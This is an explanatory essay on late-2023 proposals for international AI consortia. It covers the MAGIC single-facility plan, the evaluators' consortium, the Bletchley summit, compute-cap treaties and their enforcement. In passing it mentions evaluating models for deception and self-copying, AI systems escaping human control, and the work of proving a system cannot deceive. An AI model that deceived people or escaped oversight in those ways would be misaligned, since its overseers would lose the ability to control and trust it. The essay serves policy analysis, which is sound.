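# Late-2023 proposals for international consortia to build advanced AI or test its risks

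## What was proposed in late 2023, and why then

In October 2023, two groups of researchers, publishing nine days apart, each proposed an international consortium to address the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Both groups worried about the same few companies, but their proposed consortia would do quite different work.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a research facility backed by many states that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The member states would forbid any training run above a set size outside the facility, with a suggested initial limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scientists at the facility would work under heavy security on systems that are safe by design, and the members would share the benefits. Work on narrower AI, such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection,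 would continue as before.

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium (hereafter the evaluators' consortium) of the companies that develop AI and the independent organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities. It would not build AI itself. It would decide which tester examines which system, accredit testers for particular kinds of test, write standards and advise regulators. If a test result was alarming, it would also coordinate the response, for instance a pause by several companies at once.

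MAGIC would have states take the most advanced AI development away from companies. This ban would work only as well as governments enforced it on one another. The evaluators' consortium would leave that development with companies and have an outside body organise the testing. Testing would help only if it caught a danger in time and somebody had the power to act on a bad result.

People in this debate often call for a "CERN for AI" or an "IAEA for AI". A "CERN for AI" is a laboratory that several states fund and run together, as European states do for particle physics at CERN near Geneva. An "IAEA for AI" is an inspectorate that checks whether others keep to agreed limits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. MAGIC is mainly a CERN for AI, but it includes a ban on similar work elsewhere, whereas physicists outside CERN are free to build their own colliders.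 MAGIC's members would also have to check on one another, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite the IAEA as a model for this. The evaluators' consortium fits neither label well, since companies and testers would belong to it alongside governments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* uses the phrase for a different proposal, a European project controlled by its member countries.

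### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as better ones appear.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is harder to define. Roughly, it is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues quote OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but they concede that no agreed definition exists. A law against building AGI would have to specify what it forbids, so they propose limiting something that can be counted instead.

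The countable thing is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 32 years to get through them; a thousand such chips, running without a hitch, would need less than twelve days. (Engineers also rate chips in operations per second and use nearly the same abbreviation, which causes endless confusion. The limits in these proposals are totals.)

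A *risk evaluation* is an empirical test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, run to judge how dangerous the system is. Testers might check whether a model can deceive people, help with a cyberattack or copy itself to other computers. The field was very small in 2023. That September, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside organisations publicly known to do such work, including the Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research and the RAND Corporation, though they did not claim the list was complete.

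A *responsible scaling policy* is a company's own set of rules on which test results require stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. It sorts AI systems into safety levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed the systems of the day at level 2 and promised to test them for warning signs of level 3. The policy also required it to define the warning signs of each level before training systems of the level below. Level 4 was still undefined, and Anthropic promised to define it before training a level 3 system. That same month, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, proposed the general idea for all developers.

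### The months before the summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures when Miotti's essay *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* appeared in TIME, but the leading laboratories carried on training.

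Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, followed in April with an essay in the Financial Times, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth wanted governments to slow the race. The essay suggested an "island", a single secure facility for attempts to build such systems, with all other attempts illegal. MAGIC is recognisably a more detailed version of that idea. Within months Hogarth was chairing the British government's new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products.

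On 30 May, the signatories of a much shorter, one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Largely because Altman and Hassabis had signed, politicians could no longer treat the worry as one held only by people outside the industry.

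Politicians took up the idea of an international body for AI. Miotti recounts that US President Joe Biden and UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed one in June, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also thought the world needed one. But it was unclear what such a body would do. Miotti gave this gap as the reason for writing, because if leaders wanted a new institution, somebody had to lay out how to build it.

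Gruetzemacher and colleagues addressed a different problem. Companies were developing and releasing powerful systems with little oversight, and governments had no settled way of finding out how dangerous those systems were. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI governance specialists considered fifty possible policies and gave the highest priority to risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities. But nobody was dividing up the testing work, and there were no common standards for it. The new scaling policies made these problems more pressing, since a company that promises to stop at a certain test result needs a reliable test.

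Both groups also thought that time was short. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned the US Senate that AI would probably bring grave terrorist threats from biological and chemical weapons between 2025 and 2026. They also repeat an estimate by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, that within 18 months some organisations would have enough computing power to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4. Both men ran AI companies, so they knew the industry's plans well but also had an interest in how powerful their products sounded.

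### The texts and their authors

Miotti's essay in TIME came first. The M in MAGIC still stood for "Multilateral", and the plan took up only a few paragraphs. Miotti proposed one facility and a global moratorium on the largest training runs elsewhere, and asked the United States and Britain to use the coming summit to start the project.

The full MAGIC paper followed on 13 October. Its three authors declared equal contributions. Jason Hausenloy gave his affiliation as UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore; Claire Dennis was at Princeton University; and Miotti was head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, an AI company. The paper explicitly leaves open whether a moratorium was politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. In a few sentences, it sketches a route in which the United States and a small group of other countries impose national moratoria, which then become the basis for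 a treaty. It also presents MAGIC as one possible scenario, which an international auditing body could complement, so on that point the two proposals are less opposed than their outlines suggest.

The evaluators' paper appeared on 22 October with fifteen authors, most of them at universities and research institutes. Ross Gruetzemacher, the corresponding author, worked at Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, and Alan Chan at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Others were at Cambridge, Oxford, University College London and the National Intelligence University in the United States. Another author, Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, worked at Apollo Research, which is on the group's own list of testers, so at least one likely member of the consortium helped design it. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, a shorter version by Gruetzemacher, Chan and nine colleagues,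 went to a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning.

The two groups' concerns overlapped only partly. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote about existential risk, especially from systems that escape human control. The evaluators' group used the broader term "societal-scale risks", which covers both extreme dangers and widespread damage to financial systems, supply chains or human rights. They complained that the existing testers who worked with leading companies looked only at extreme dangers.

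Two further texts belong to the MAGIC side. "Taking control", a set of recommendations dated 31 October, asked the governments at the summit for MAGIC, a global limit on training compute, and a rule that companies must show a system to be safe before they build it. A later forum post, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, cites it as the work of Miotti and a co-author with the initials AW. A draft treaty under Miotti's name, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed in November. Its main provision is a ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. It also covers emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an arms race. It left the signatories to negotiate the agency that would enforce all this, which suggests that Miotti saw the ban as urgent and thought the institution could follow.

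Miotti is the only person who contributed to all four MAGIC texts. Miotti was still calling for a treaty in June 2026, by then as founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

### The Bletchley Park summit

The summit that Miotti had in mind took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They were the obvious audience for the MAGIC proposal. The evaluators' group published its proposal ten days before the summit opened, but its plan was more modest. The group would collect comments, do more research, hold workshops and find money, and then create the consortium.

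Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies that might differ from country to country, and to support an international research network. They set no limit on development and created no body with power over it. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text on catastrophic risk was an achievement, but it required asking very little of either.

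A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement names ten countries and the European Union, but not China. It also names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models before and after release, and planned to share results and work towards common standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do such testing. The participants also backed a scientific report, led by Bengio, on the state of the field.

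This was much closer to the second proposal than to the first, since companies would still develop AI and outsiders would test it. But the testers would be state institutes, each working within its own country's laws, and no joint body would assign tests, accredit testers or order a halt. The governments adopted neither design, which is unsurprising because officials usually settle the text of such a declaration well before the leaders arrive, and both papers were less than three weeks old.

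Parts of both proposals came up in the summit discussions. In the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants raised tighter restrictions on frontier development and "potentially even a pause" in some of it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' summaries. They said this would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. Participants in another roundtable described company safety policies as "just the baseline", and those in a third put a coordinated approach to evaluations among the priorities for the next twelve months. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records a suggestion that in some circumstances governments should presume models dangerous until proven safe. "Taking control" had asked for something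 similar the day before the summit opened. Participants put this suggestion on a list of more ambitious policies to discuss at later summits in South Korea and France.

Only the testing strand grew. In November 2024 several governments joined their institutes in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the AI Security Institute reports in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it now concentrates on the science of testing.

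## One international facility for advanced AI research

The governments' network of institutes tests AI that companies have already built, whereas MAGIC would build the most advanced AI itself. Hausenloy and colleagues describe four features of MAGIC: exclusivity, a focus on safety, tight security, and collective support from many states. Their discussion of each feature's limitations is often more informative than their case in favour.

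They argue for exclusivity because an AI system might improve quickly during training, so an audit of the finished system could come too late. They point out that governments can control a hazard such as a biological weapon before anyone has built it, and they want the same for AI. Somebody would have to watch the training constantly and be able to abort it, which they conclude requires a monopoly in one central facility. This conclusion is the weakest step, because inspectors could in principle watch training just as closely in several laboratories.

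The MAGIC proposal cites CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, as precedents for concentrating a technology in one place. But CERN and ITER are unique only because they cost so much. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a competing collider until 2011, and several of ITER's members have smaller fusion machines of their own. Cost did not limit advanced AI to one facility in the same way. The proposal quotes an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model. MAGIC's monopoly would therefore have to come from law, and neither precedent is evidence that a legal monopoly on research can last.

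CERN is also a poor model for a secretive laboratory because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. To support their claim that CERN has exclusive control of its facilities, Hausenloy and colleagues cite a news item about one of its experiments releasing data to the public.

### From GPT-4 to something safer

MAGIC's research would begin with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant systems at about the level of GPT-4. Its scientists would experiment with designs that are easier to interpret and have known limits, rather than train a bigger model as a company normally would. Their first goal would be a system only as capable as existing models but provably safe. If they managed that, they would slowly build more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

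The proposal is to start again from GPT-4's level because nobody understands the internal workings of current models, which is why engineers call them "black boxes". Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after release. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it finds out some of what the model can do. They call such systems unbounded because nobody can state their limits in advance.

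Elsewhere the paper gives a different order of work. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would turn to general-purpose AI only after automating research in such fields. MAGIC could perhaps do both at once, but the difference matters to the states that pay for it, because narrow tools might give them something useful early, while the search for a provably safe GPT-4 might give them nothing for years.

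It is also unclear what would count as proof of safety. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025, the current version of a text written for the 2023 summit) gives examples of what a developer might have to show, such as that a system cannot deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. These examples fall short of proving that a system is safe, and Miotti admits that experts do not know how to prove it. MAGIC might therefore have to stop at its first goal, with the ban on everybody else's work still in force. If advanced AI is as dangerous as its supporters believe, stopping would be better than carrying on, but it could be hard to persuade a finance ministry to fund a facility on those terms.

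Successful research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC's scientists learned to get the same ability from a much smaller black-box model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues raise this problem and want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

### Cognitive emulation and open agency

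The paper covers its safer designs in a single footnote, which names cognitive emulation and the "Open Agency model". It concedes that it lacks "substantial empirical evidence" for safer architectures in general, and that neither design could compete with black-box systems that use more computing power. This disadvantage is an example of a "safety tax", the speed or ability that a developer gives up for safety. In a competitive market, developers who refuse to give these up tend to win, so the paper argues that the safer designs need a ban on the others.

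Cognitive emulation came from Conjecture, where Miotti worked. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes the aim as copying the steps of human thought without copying the physical brain. A chess program built this way, for example, would play well for the same reasons a strong human player does. Engineers would break a task into small steps and build a component for each. They would keep track of every part whose workings nobody understands and try to have as few of those parts as possible. If the system stays within the range of human ability, its failures should look like human failures, which people have long experience of containing.

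One reader commented below the essay that people are not good at this, citing the companies racing to build AI. Conjecture openly compared the hand-built approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

Outsiders had little to test, since Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear of helping its competitors. In *2 Years*, Conjecture described itself as "all in" on the approach at the start of 2024. By then it was combining language models with ordinary software and hoped to make each small step perfectly accurate before joining the steps together. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the company's plans under a new name, cognitive software. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder, ran the company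 until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group.

The open agency model is harder to identify because two proposals have similar names. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, suggested dividing a large job among separate AI systems. Some would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a deadline. No single system would both choose the plan and act on it. But the MAGIC paper's one-line description, which separates modelling the world from planning and acting, fits a more mathematical design by David Dalrymple. He published it under the name davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

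In Dalrymple's design, people and AI tools would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, one that human experts can understand. They would then define unacceptable outcomes in the same mathematical language. An AI system would search for a way of acting, and a separate program would have to check a proof that, within the model, acting this way was very unlikely to lead to those outcomes. AI could speed up the search for a proof, but an AI error could not make the checking program accept a false one. Since any single model will be wrong somewhere, the proof would have to hold across a range of models.

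The guarantee covers only that range of models. If none of them includes the thing that goes wrong, the proof can be valid and still offer no protection. A commenter on the post added that finding a policy good enough to pass the check may amount to building and aligning an AGI. Dalrymple thought that if one of the plan's assumptions failed, people would find out before using the system, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

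ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, took up Dalrymple's line of research as a programme with a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The agency planned to give £18m to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. It funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, then cancelled this part of the programme, according to the project list in *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the teams.

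ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that demands proofs of this kind before letting an AI act. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, judged in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. She moved the emphasis to tools for producing mathematically verified software, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA also wrote that events had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

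MAGIC arguably predicted something like this, since a slow and careful line of research lost ground to ordinary models in an open race. ARIA's change of course does not refute the mathematics, and better AI may make proofs much easier to produce. But neither line of research has yet produced a provably safe system as capable as GPT-4. A facility that opened today would have some useful tools but would still need to find a safe design.

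### Keeping the work secret

Criminals and foreign governments would want to steal MAGIC's models, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose security like that of nuclear weapons work. Sensitive computers would be air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) and use specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the buildings. Each group of scientists would know only its own part of the project. Scientists would also undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", which seems to mean scrutiny of their finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep former staff out of similar projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a site such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

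The proposal's legal provisions need more work. International organisations do not have criminal courts or prisons, so either the host country or the scientists' home countries would have to enforce secrecy, and the proposal does not specify which. The non-compete clauses would add little inside member states, where the ban would already make similar advanced work illegal. They would matter most when a scientist moved to a country outside the treaty, but a court there would have little reason to enforce them.

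As evidence that large secrets can last, the authors cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. They write that the US military kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The end date is wrong, since President Truman announced the bomb in August 1945. More importantly, Soviet intelligence learned the secret from two physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, who was younger, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was close to a copy of it.

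Fuchs had arrived with a team of scientists from Britain, and the Americans had relied on British assurances about its members. MAGIC would recruit from many countries and would need assurances from all of them. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges this tension and suggests that many states could take part in the ban while only a small, carefully selected group of scientists did the most advanced research. Restricting what each research group knows about the others' work would also be difficult. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wanted scientists to discuss their problems across groups, and the army reluctantly allowed it. Researchers studying AI systems that nobody yet understands would probably want the same.

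A theft from MAGIC could also do damage sooner than the theft of the bomb's design did. Soviet engineers had the design by 1945 but still needed years to produce the plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and a thief with enough chips could run it almost immediately. Spies are already a concern for AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. One closed site should be easier to guard than several companies with thousands of employees and customers to serve. Security is therefore a real argument for MAGIC because a single site could make theft harder, but the Manhattan Project gives no reason to expect that theft would fail.

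### Several laboratories instead of one

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising safety research could make it inefficient, and that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They also think that researchers could work remotely instead of all moving to one site. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would provide computing power to outside users through a "compute bank".

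The paper mentions only "further tradeoffs for security and control", which seems like an understatement. Every extra laboratory means more guards, administrators and scientists to vet. If the laboratories share their models, a spy needs to get into only one of them. Otherwise, they cannot easily check or build on one another's work. Remote access is even harder to fit into the design, because researchers cannot log in remotely to an air-gapped computer.

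One compromise would be to keep the most capable models at one or two sites and have the other laboratories work on theory and smaller systems. That would limit the damage from a leak, but most groups would be unable to experiment on the models that matter most, and MAGIC would lose much of the variety the network was meant to provide. The Manhattan Project was also a network, with major sites in New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington State, and Soviet intelligence had sources at more than one site.

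### Alarms, halts and drills

The MAGIC paper calls for a way to abort training at the first signs of dangerous abilities, but gives no procedure. Miotti later added an emergency system in which regulators would monitor the development of frontier AI, including any work still allowed outside MAGIC. If the risk passed an agreed level, they would alert MAGIC and the relevant officials, then halt the training run or withdraw the model from use. Miotti calls this a "kill switch", but in practice officials would contact the developer, or the company supplying its computing power, and tell it to stop.

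A single country could prepare to take dangerous AI systems offline before any treaty existed. Its government would register every project above a certain amount of training compute, employ a small monitoring team, and keep a direct line to the executives and researchers involved. Every few months it would hold a drill. In Miotti's example, officials imagine that a new way of writing prompts lets ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. They contact OpenAI and arrange to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The officials would learn how long a withdrawal takes and where communication breaks down.

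The drills are probably the most practical idea in the MAGIC design. They are cheap and could expose mundane failures, such as an out-of-date phone number, before an emergency. But a planned interruption of a few minutes tests whether a willing company can switch its product off, and is a poor test of what would happen if the company disputed the danger and stood to lose a lot of money. Officials also could not withdraw a model that somebody had stolen, or one that its developer had published for anyone to download.

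The United States has since begun work on detection. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, and at its first meeting the group assigned one of them to establish ways to report AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. But Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. No law therefore gives it the power to order a halt.

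## The ban on large training runs everywhere else

MAGIC's monopoly would need to be enforced by law in every country where somebody could train a large model. The laws would limit training compute in three tiers. Below a *danger threshold*, anyone could train a model. Between that and a higher *moratorium threshold*, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptably low. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC could train models. Hausenloy and colleagues called the two thresholds the "Frontier Threshold" and the "Horizon Threshold", and suggested a figure only for the upper one, 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty of November 2023 kept that figure and set the lower threshold at 10^21 FLOP.

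### What 10^24 operations can train

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens it learns from (words or pieces of words), and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program corrects it. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

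Nvidia's H100, the chip most AI companies wanted in 2023, can perform roughly a million billion operations a second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume 40% of that speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish the run in about 29 days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run would cost about $2m. Many companies could afford that, so the ban would affect many more organisations than the few that lead the field.

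The danger threshold is 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times lower. A single H100 would cross it in the same 29 days, for about $2,000, while training a model with a billion parameters on 170 billion tokens. Developers who cross it would have to deal with a regulator, and they would include university groups and perhaps some hobbyists, even though Miotti correctly argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP.

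Miotti describes 10^24 as "around the size of ChatGPT". To support this cap, Miotti cites GPT-4's high marks in law and university entrance exams, forecasts of AGI within a few years, and a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec of when computers would match the brain. These are reasons for a low cap, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well. Moravec's comparison also concerned processing power, which is a rate, whereas the cap limits total computation. Miotti also mistakenly warns that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is "too low", when the danger would come from a threshold that is too high.

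In 2023 the cap was slightly above the compute used to train Meta's best free model and well below that used for the best commercial one. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the cap. The leading companies would therefore have had to return to smaller training runs, which is much harder to ask for than a pause.

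### The text of the draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has fourteen articles and would take effect sixty days after a second state ratified it. Under Article II, members must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the moratorium threshold, for civilian or military purposes. This goes much further than a limit on training. GPT-4 was already on sale, so members would have had to withdraw it. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, had been free to download since September 2023. Anyone with a copy would have been breaking the law.

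The rule on possession would also make the cap hard to lower. Suppose a company legally trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a year later the members cut the cap to 3 × 10^23. The company would then own an illegal model, because the draft doesn't exempt models that were legal when they were trained. Companies would lobby against any lower cap that required them to destroy a working product.

"Taking control" explicitly allows MAGIC to exceed the moratorium threshold, but the draft treaty seems to have no such exception for its own agency. Under Article VI, a future agency would research "highly powerful" AI, and members could lift the threshold once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Until then, Article II would bind whichever member hosted the agency. The agency's scientists could not even keep a copy of GPT-4 to experiment on, although MAGIC's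 research would begin with models of that kind. Negotiators could add an exception in one sentence, but there is also a case for leaving it out, because if nobody knows how to control a system of a certain size, it will be just as dangerous in an international laboratory.

Article II also bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes. The draft defines this as AI that achieves human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and is not confined to one field. Judging by Miotti's own evidence from the exams, GPT-4 came close to that in 2023. A court could easily find that the leading models of 2026 qualify, which is the kind of argument that counting operations was meant to avoid.

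A definition in Article I of the draft counts only 32-bit operations, which work on numbers 32 binary digits long. Companies train large models mostly with 16-bit numbers, and sometimes with 8-bit ones, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Read literally, the draft would not count most of the computation in a modern training run.

Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. But Article VI makes the agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds, so it is unclear who would make the final decision. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, because members promise only to negotiate in good faith over creating it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, one of the draft's models, could assign inspections to the IAEA, which had already existed for more than ten years.

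Each member would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, though the draft doesn't say how many chips would count as large. The reporting system would have to let somebody check the declared sites and detect secret ones, but members would negotiate the rules for outside investigators later. Each member would also have to prepare and test the kind of emergency plan that Miotti wanted for MAGIC. Reports of suspected dangerous projects would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, which together have most of the leading developers, can each veto any action.

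### A ceiling for the joint laboratory

The draft also borrows from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the treaty would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, ban development unconditionally above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and set up an international commission.

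The threshold above which only Bilge's laboratory could train models is lower than MAGIC's. It would cover even a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. But the laboratory's own upper limit is only slightly above the estimates for GPT-4, so it could study the kind of system that already existed and could not go much beyond it, whereas MAGIC would decide for itself when to build something more powerful. Bilge's ceiling better addresses the worry that an international laboratory might lose control of its own system, but member states would be paying for a laboratory limited to the level of 2023 until they agreed to raise the ceiling.

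Both treaties are far stricter than the laws that use the same measure. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Neither forbids a model because of the amount of compute used to train it. MAGIC's threshold was ordinary among treaty proposals. Scholefield and colleagues also list one at 10^24 FLOP and another, from the campaign group PauseAI, at 10^25 FLOP.

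### Who would count the operations

Hausenloy and colleagues would first enforce the ban through the cloud-computing companies that rent chips to most AI developers. Each government would order the companies in its territory to block any training run above the cap. The MAGIC paper claims this would need no extra domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for routine business and to enforce their terms of service.

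The ban would be hard to enforce through cloud companies alone. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. It may not know whether the customer is training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions from users. A customer could also split a run between two providers, and neither would see the total. Google, Meta and xAI train models on their own chips, so they would be reporting their own runs. "Taking control", published within weeks of the MAGIC paper, accepts that a government would have to monitor advanced AI development and might eventually need monitoring built into the hardware.

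Governments would give even less weight to records from each other's cloud companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rejects voluntary declarations of hardware because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, proposes a much more detailed successor to the 2023 cap. It keeps the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP.

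To make these limits verifiable, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, at least at first, because the technology for checking them remotely is at an early stage.

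It would still leave a gap. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed perform 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a small cluster could cross the monitoring threshold unobserved. The same cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24, which is presumably the figure Scher and colleagues had in mind.

Even in a monitored facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model, ideally without seeing the owner's secrets. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that somebody might deceive the monitors, or that a rival state might merely suspect that this had happened. Governments could then demand to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but this would also end the lawful uses that the cap is meant to protect. A state may also refuse to open its military data centres,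 whether or not they contain anything illegal.

In the longer run, Hausenloy and colleagues want a "chip directory" that records where AI chips are. They would add export controls on the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them, which would also press states to join. New chips are the easiest to record because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett expects much more trouble with chips that dealers have already sold, especially smuggled ones with no paperwork. Starting with cloud companies and leaving hardware for later, as the MAGIC plan does, is therefore risky, because every year without a directory adds to the number of untracked chips that somebody must eventually find.

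### How fast the cap would have to fall

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, a cap meant to hold ability constant must, after t months, have fallen to

10^24 × 2^(−t/h) FLOP.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a widely used 2024 estimate of eight months for h, equivalent to a gain of 2.83 times a year. At that rate, the November 2023 cap should have come down to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP three years later.

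Later estimates vary widely. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows what each end of the range would mean, and includes a rate of 10 times a year for illustration.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time (h) | Cap after three years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
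| 60 times | 2.0 months | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 hours |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 8,000, so the formula gives negotiators very little to agree on. Part of the difficulty is deciding when two models are equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's ability, then looks for later models that reached the same level with less compute. Any such estimate depends on the tests used, so a government that wanted a looser cap could favor different tests.

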